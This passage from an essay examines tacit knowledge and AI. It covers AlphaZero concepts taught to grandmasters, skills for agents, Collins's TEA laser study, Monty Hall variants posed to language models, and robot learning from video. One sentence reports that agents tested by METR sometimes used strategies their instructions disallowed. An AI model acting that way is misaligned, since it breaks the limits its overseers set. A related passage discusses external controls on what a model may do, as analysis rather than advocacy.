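- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning must share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

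The second condition answers an objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which rule guides a speaker when several rules fit everything she says, much as Gourlay asked about cyclists. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately might give the same answers as one with a single mechanism. The two could be distinguished by changing what produces one answer, because the other answers would also change only if the same mechanism produced them.

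Davies doubted that networks could meet the third condition. A network represents "coffee" by a pattern of numbers, and the pattern in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have nothing in common, different mechanisms might handle them. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and this similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to handle similar inputs.

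Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 changed some of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to rewordings of the question and did not affect most unrelated facts. Anthropic reports a similar result from asking Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

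These experiments are good evidence against simple memorisation, but they don't show exactly where the mechanism is. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. A successful edit may therefore override the old mechanism without changing it. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts.

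Even if she is right, a model with tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands can tell anyone who asks, so Polanyi would not have called that knowledge tacit. He was describing a person who relies on clues while attending to the whole they form, and Davies's conditions require neither a person nor attention. Claude's way of adding is closer to Polanyi's examples, because Claude uses one method and describes another. Its knowledge of that method would also be tacit in Davies's sense if a single mechanism found the last digit for every pair of numbers in which one ends in 6 and the other in 9.

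Budding also distinguishes structures that are hard to find from any that would be impossible to describe even in principle. Only an indescribable structure would support the claim that nobody could state what an expert knows. Claude's method of addition was hard to find, but two sentences are enough to describe it roughly.

### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero can't explain its play, because it outputs only moves and a forecast of the result. It learned chess entirely from its own games, so nobody gave it human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many close matches between human chess concepts and what the network represents.

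Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people don't already have. Their method works roughly like this:

1. They take a position in which AlphaZero's search clearly prefers one line of play to another.
2. They record the network's internal numbers after each move in both lines. One of the layers they used has 16,384 of them.
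3. They look for a set of weights that gives the preferred line a higher weighted sum than the rejected line at each step. Among the sets that do this, they choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. This set of weights is the "concept".
4. They find other positions where the same weights favour AlphaZero's choice, and train an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero on some of them. They keep the concept only if the copy then plays better in the rest.
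5. They discard concepts that are not easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

As a simple example of the third step, suppose there are only three internal numbers, with values of 3, 1 and 0 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 2 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give a sum of 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one, so the first number is enough to define the concept. With thousands of numbers and several moves, a computer has to search for the weights. The fourth step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

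The researchers then tested some of these concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, without telling them what the concepts were. Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
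|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king just enough that White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced.

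Anyone who knows chess can follow this explanation of a single position. The general concept is harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they admit that this description may not capture the concept. A second position that illustrates the same concept looks quite different. The grandmasters learned from examples, as Polanyi's apprentices did, and the method produced no written description of the concept.

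The grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may have prompted them to look for stranger ones, though Schut and colleagues argue that champions already look for unusual moves. The weaker copy of AlphaZero learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

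### Written instructions for agents

People can also pass know-how to a model in writing. Developers now often give AI agents "skills", packages of instructions for particular kinds of task, which the agent reads before or during its work. SkillsBench, a test published in early 2026, compared how agents performed without skills, with skills that people had prepared, and with skills that the models had written for themselves. It covered more than 80 tasks in 11 fields, and programs checked the results.

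The prepared skills raised the share of tasks completed by about 16 percentage points on average. The gain was over 50 points in health care and under 5 in software engineering, perhaps because models have already learned far more about programming from public text. The prepared skills made results worse on some tasks. The skills the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average.

This last result isn't strong evidence that models can't state what they have learned. A model that wrote down everything it had learned about a task would gain little from reading it back, since the same weights already guide its work. A better test would give the instructions to a weaker model or to a person. Giving novices GPT-4o's guide to tutoring was such a test, and the guide helped most when GPT-4o had teachers' replies to work from.

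SkillsBench provides good evidence that people still know useful procedures that they can explain to models. These can be ordinary, such as which file format an office uses or which check to run first. A model can't work them out if they aren't in its training text, but an employee could explain them in a minute.

### "Polanyi's Revenge"

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained in a 2021 essay, "Polanyi's Revenge", that AI researchers were neglecting knowledge that people can state. Networks succeeded first at recognising faces and speech, where people can't state the rules. Researchers then trained them the same way for tasks whose rules people know. One system learned to solve Rubik's cube from billions of examples. Companies turned their standard procedures into data so that a network could learn the procedures from it. Kambhampati compared this to a new employee who refuses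 to hear how the company works and insists on learning by watching.

He thought the practice made systems less safe, less correct and less accountable. A network may learn a rule only approximately and fail in cases its trainers didn't foresee. Someone harmed by its decision can't dispute the rule it used, because nobody has written that rule down.

One of his examples, a commercial system for detecting melanoma, supports him less well. The system often made mistakes when a harmless mole had a surgeon's ink mark next to it. Learning was the right choice, because no dermatologist could have written adequate rules for recognising melanoma from pixels. Dermatologists could have said that ink doesn't matter, but they would probably have thought of it only after seeing the mistakes.

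Language models have since partly resolved Kambhampati's complaint, because people can now give them advice in ordinary words. But a model doesn't execute written rules the way MYCIN did, and the agents METR tested sometimes used strategies that their instructions disallowed. A rule that must always hold is safer in an ordinary program that checks or limits what the model does.

### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

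Cheng cites Kambhampati's essay to support a nearly opposite view, that a language model's valuable abilities are precisely those that no set of readable rules can fully capture. The argument is by contradiction. If we could fully explain a language model, we would have readable rules that describe its behaviour for every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, but expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules can't exist.

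The claim about expert systems is the weak step in the argument. Their history is evidence about the rules that people managed to collect, mostly through interviews, not about every possible rule set. The soybean program derived readable rules that did better than the pathologists' own. The task was narrow, but the result shows that better rules can exist than the ones experts give in interviews.

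The conclusion also goes further than the proof. Even if nobody can write rules for everything a model does, it doesn't follow that its valuable abilities are the ones nobody can explain. People may still be able to explain many of those abilities one at a time.

Cheng argues that models can't explain themselves either, because Gödel's theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem concerns what a system of axioms can prove and doesn't rule out self-description. Even short programs can print their own complete text. Cheng adds that if a larger model explained a smaller one, someone would have to explain the larger one. But we can check an explanation without explaining the person or model that gave it. For example, Biederman and Shiffrar's page on chick sexing was tested on novices, who improved, and the test didn't require a theory of how Biederman's brain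 works.

AlphaZero's concepts are a fairer test of the claim, because they come from a valuable ability that people couldn't already explain. The results partly fit the claim. The researchers could find the concepts, store them as lists of numbers and probably teach some of them, but they couldn't put them adequately into words. This is evidence that people can learn from a model's ability before anyone has a rule for it, but it doesn't show that no rule exists. The pre-eclampsia case fits the claim less well, because the main step of a useful diagnosis was easy to put into words, although the network was also doing much else.

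A model can state a result completely and still leave people with work to do to understand it. Chuma and colleagues recount that in July 2026 someone used an AI model called Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, an old conjecture about when a polynomial mapping has a polynomial inverse. A brief calculation verifies the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao compared the bare construction to a "massive miracle" and worked through it in a "digestion" of his own. Even an explanation of why the counterexample works doesn't explain how the model found it.

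Cheng accepts that partial explanations are scientifically valuable and can make systems safer, but advises relying less on training a model to behave well and more on limits outside it, such as controls on which files it may open. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, because incomplete explanations are already reason enough for caution. It is also close to Kambhampati's position, because someone has to write down which files the model may open.

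## Knowledge held in bodies and communities

A model can't learn from text what nobody has written. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has spent decades among physicists, divides the knowledge that people leave unsaid into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. They may keep it secret, forget to mention it or not realise that it matters.
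- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life.

Collins illustrates collective knowledge by contrasting a salute with a greeting. A soldier can make the same movement for every salute, but a greeting has to suit the occasion, and one that pleases a friend may seem hostile or mad to a stranger. He thinks further inquiry could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody yet knows how to do this for collective knowledge.

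### The laser that wouldn't work

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. Several people he spoke to had tried to do so from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Laboratories learned by visiting people who had a working laser, telephoning them or exchanging staff. Twice, a laboratory tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

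Competition explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done the thing but never lets anyone else do it. Another scientist said he told visitors the truth, but "not the whole truth".

In other cases the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. But another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

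Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes another missing detail. The laser had a large, heavy capacitor, which stores charge and releases it in a pulse. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would put it on the bench and run a long lead up to the top electrode. A long lead has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needs a very sudden pulse. People who had visited a working laser could copy its metal frame, which held the capacitor just above the electrode, without knowing anything about inductance.

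Collins admits that he chose an unusual field, one that was new and experimental, where unstated knowledge is easier to see. He also doesn't claim that building the laser from publications alone is impossible. The advice about the lead fits in one sentence, and physicists later wrote it down. The study is therefore good evidence that scientific papers omit things that builders need, but not that papers have to omit them.

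A language model trained on everything in print in 1971 would not have had that sentence. It might still have inferred the answer from writing about other equipment, since one of the laser's developers compared the work to the "black art" of building radar transmitters.

### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne apply this history to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that new science begins mostly as talk within small groups of experts and reaches print later, so a model that learns from text is weakest where research is newest.

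Their main example is a paper by a physics professor who attacked the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to a few specialists, who agreed to explain why they wouldn't follow it up. One of them praised its clear writing and figures. Collins put together eight reasons for ignoring it:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong.
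3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle of people.
8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were "past \[their\] sell-by date".

The physicists gave all of these except the first, which Collins added from his own knowledge of how scientists learn their trade.

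A program could check several of these reasons, for example by looking up the author's publications and counting how often the journal cites itself. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody knows where to set the limit for self-citation, and joke that their own paper might exceed it because it cites Collins so often. They also argue that a filter based on what most physicists write would exclude every radical idea. The specialists knew this danger, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". When the physicist Joe Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than people believed, his colleagues examined the claim because they respected him.

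These are good reasons to doubt a simple filter, but Collins and Thorne didn't test a language model on the fringe paper. Gong and colleagues trained a small model on journals' past decisions, and it predicted where papers had appeared better than a panel of editors did. This suggests that published outcomes can reveal a good deal about a community's unstated standards, at least for work that resembles what the community has judged before.

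### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat. Door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, so door B has a two-in-three chance and the contestant should switch.

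In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching doors, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that either people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online and the model had absorbed their answers, or developers had corrected the model by hand.

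In April 2025 they tried a version they had invented. After the apocalypse, a few survivors play the game with boxes instead of doors, and a contestant who has chosen box A sees a goat in box C. They asked the 20 models in their panel whether the contestant should change boxes, and every answer was yes. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only as part of the setting or to say that it made no difference.

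They also asked people and received 14 replies. They discarded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one. Two people wrongly gave the odds as 50:50, and one sensibly asked for box C, where the goat was already visible.

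This comparison is flawed because Collins and Thorne had just explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people, so the apocalypse stood out as the thing that had changed. The models got only the new version. Their answer is also defensible, since the survivors had agreed to play a game whose prize is a car. But even if we count the four discarded replies against the people, ten out of 14 took the goat's value into account and none of the 20 models did, so differences in wording probably don't explain the whole gap.

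Collins and Thorne expect models to solve this version within a year or two, because their paper publishes the answer. They conclude that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down more solutions. But models that had become better at reasoning would also solve the puzzle, so success wouldn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to give older and newer models unpublished variants.

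One result in Collins and Thorne's own paper counts against their argument. Collins made up a version in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way in, so the contestant can tell where they went. ChatGPT "handled this version perfectly", and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Fraser's version with glass doors may have helped, but a correct answer still required recognising that droppings reveal where a goat is, just as glass does.

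The problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad were new too, and two companies' models solved five of the six. Developers can also improve models without new human writing by training them on automatic checks of their own attempts. Collins and Thorne accept that better design and training improve performance, and that machines may contribute to fields where experts already agree on the methods. They could count Olympiad mathematics among those fields, but then they can't also hold that models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked". Their explanation remains plausible for puzzles that became famous, such as Fraser's.

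They also describe the opposite problem, which they call overshadowing. So many texts agree on the answer to a standard problem that a model gives that answer even when a small change to the problem has made it absurd. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, as in the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. When asked how a farmer and one goat could cross a river in a boat that holds both, it had the farmer make several trips, as in the old riddle where he must also take a wolf and a cabbage.

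People make similar mistakes. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know that it was Noah. Overshadowing is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks intelligence, but it shows that more text doesn't always fix the problem.

### Relevance and a body with needs

A model would very likely answer "a goat" if asked directly whether starving survivors would rather have a goat or a car. If so, the models in the panel had the relevant fact but didn't bring it up. Dreyfus explained this sort of failure by arguing that things matter to people because their bodies get hungry, cold and tired.

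He developed the argument in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher, had described how people deal with familiar things without first forming a mental picture of them, and some AI researchers had tried to build machines on this idea. Dreyfus thought that they had left out learning, allowed for only a few fixed responses, or gone back to storing representations. He preferred a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had recorded brain activity in rabbits as they smelled things. It works roughly as follows:

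1. The rabbit sniffs a carrot. The part of its brain that handles smell settles into one of several stable patterns of activity, depending on what such smells have meant to the rabbit before.
2. The pattern stands for "something to eat", and the brain keeps no separate description of the smell. The rabbit is immediately ready to eat the carrot or carry it off.
3. If the action goes badly, the brain shifts to another pattern. If it goes well, the success adjusts how the rabbit will respond next time.
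4. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all its other patterns change slightly too.

On this account, an animal's past successes and failures shape what it notices, so it doesn't search a store of facts for the relevant ones. Dreyfus gives the example of a teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corners but opens a window when the room gets too warm. She never has to work out that writing "open windows" on the board leaves the windows shut. He thought this removed the frame problem and explained even how the racing expert sees why a horse's allergy matters.

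But what the rabbit learns to notice depends on its needs. Dreyfus therefore returned to the conclusion he and his brother had reached in 1988, that a machine would need a body like ours. A program would have to include a model of such a body, including its cultural background, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building that.

The objection to the Dreyfus brothers' earlier argument also applies here. A learner might pick up what matters to people without having a body like theirs. A vet can tell what matters to a cow without wanting to eat grass. Hubert Dreyfus could answer that the vet also has a body and knows what pain is. We don't know how much a learner must have in common with people to understand what matters to them.

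### Lowney against Collins

According to Lowney, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on bodily skill that nobody can turn into instructions. Collins thought that they would never drive through traffic to a destination, because that takes a social understanding of other drivers. Driverless cars now drive through traffic to destinations, contrary to both predictions.

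Lowney thinks that both men noticed something real but defended it badly. Collins holds that if a machine can perform a skill, the skill was already explicable, since engineers can describe the machine's parts and how they work together. He therefore has to concede that another skill was explicable each time a machine succeeds at one. Lowney replies that engineers can build a machine that performs a skill without making the knowledge explicit. A neural network that copies a bodily skill may be as hard to describe as the skill itself. We couldn't tell whether a steam engine was working or broken even from a complete physical description, because that depends on what the engine is for.

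Lowney also accuses Collins of treating bodies and communities differently. Collins says a computer can't tell when someone has misspelled a word on purpose. He admits a programmer could add code for a particular case, but denies that this would capture the social understanding behind it. Lowney thinks the same is true of bodies. A martial artist may try for months to follow an instruction about using the hips in a punch before the body finds the movement. Describing the successful movement afterwards as a chain of causes leaves out all the alternatives the body tried.

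Lowney is right that a working machine isn't an explanation. AlphaZero plays superb chess, but researchers could put only some of what it had learned into words. However, his position is compatible with any success machines might have, so we can't use it to predict which skills they will fail to learn. We have to look at what happens when engineers try to teach machines those skills.

### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

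Many current robots learn from demonstrations. People operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Engineers then train a vision-language-action model to produce the movements from the images and an instruction. They usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot trained on web text and pictures and on demonstrations. It can obey "move coke can to Taylor Swift", because it recognises her picture from the web and has learned to move objects from the demonstrations. It fails at "untie the shoelace" if nobody demonstrated that skill. The robot can learn what to do from the web text and pictures, but they contain little about how to move.

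Robots can also fail at tasks that look familiar. Xueyang Zhou and colleagues reported in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that leading models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. Success fell to zero when the researchers changed things such as the objects, their starting positions and the instructions. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the object with an irrelevant one.

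Ye, Ge and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tried to supply the missing knowledge from video. Their model, DreamZero, had learned from web video to predict what a scene will look like next. They trained it further on about 500 hours of robot recordings to predict the next images and the robot's movements together. In tests on real robots in new places and on new tasks, it made more than twice as much progress as the best vision-language-action models.

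Video of other bodies also helped DreamZero. Adding 12 minutes of video showing people doing tasks, or 20 minutes showing a different robot, improved its scores on tasks absent from its training by over 42 per cent. The gain is relative, so a score of 30 would rise to about 43. The scoring gives credit for partial progress, so a higher score doesn't mean the robot finished the task.

*MotorMind* (2026) reported in September that robot models remain limited by the movements in their training data, and that a new setting commonly requires new demonstrations. Somatic knowledge is therefore still a gap in current systems. However, DreamZero, which has no hunger or pain, got better at unfamiliar movements by watching. This counts against the idea that a machine must have human needs to acquire human physical skills, though the robots are still far too limited for the evidence to be conclusive.

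### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work combines all three of Collins's kinds of knowledge, and a randomised trial has tested how far a language model's advice can replace them. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent).

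There were too few successes in the trial for us to learn much about the whole series. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered novices slightly or helped them considerably. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better.

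The result fits the history of the TEA laser, where good written information wasn't enough even for professional physicists. But no group in the trial learned from an experienced colleague at the bench, so we can't tell whether personal teaching would have raised the success rate, or whether the tasks were too hard for beginners in the time they had.

### What a recording could supply

The laser builders let visitors look around and remember what they saw, but Collins thinks custom kept visitors from taking photographs. A photograph would have shown the capacitor above the electrode, even if neither host nor visitor knew why it was there. Pictures and video can therefore preserve relational knowledge that nobody has recognised as knowledge, but interviews can't. The obstacles are secrecy, cost and people's reluctance to let an employer record what they know.

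Much somatic knowledge is also missing because few people have recorded it. Video doesn't show how hard a chick sexer presses on a chick, but a glove with pressure sensors might. Ye and colleagues suggest that future models could learn from touch and force as well as images. A recording of a person's movements may not be enough for a robot, which has different joints and motors. When the team moved DreamZero to a new robot, it needed 30 minutes of that robot's own movements, a kind of practice that a machine can get without being human.

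Experts' conversations can also be recorded. Collins and Thorne accept that a model could learn from listening to physicists talk, but they think it would be dangerous to let models learn from speech in general, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions and a model's developers might not. They also doubt that listening is enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still thinks he lacks something they got from their earlier training in physics. Someone could record the lectures, exercises and corrections in that training, but a student also has to attempt the exercises and make mistakes.

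No recording can contain a judgement that the community hasn't made yet. When Weber made his claim, physicists had to decide whether he deserved a hearing, and their decision helped settle what their field would take seriously. A model trained on all their earlier conversations might have correctly predicted what they would accept, but they could still have changed their minds.
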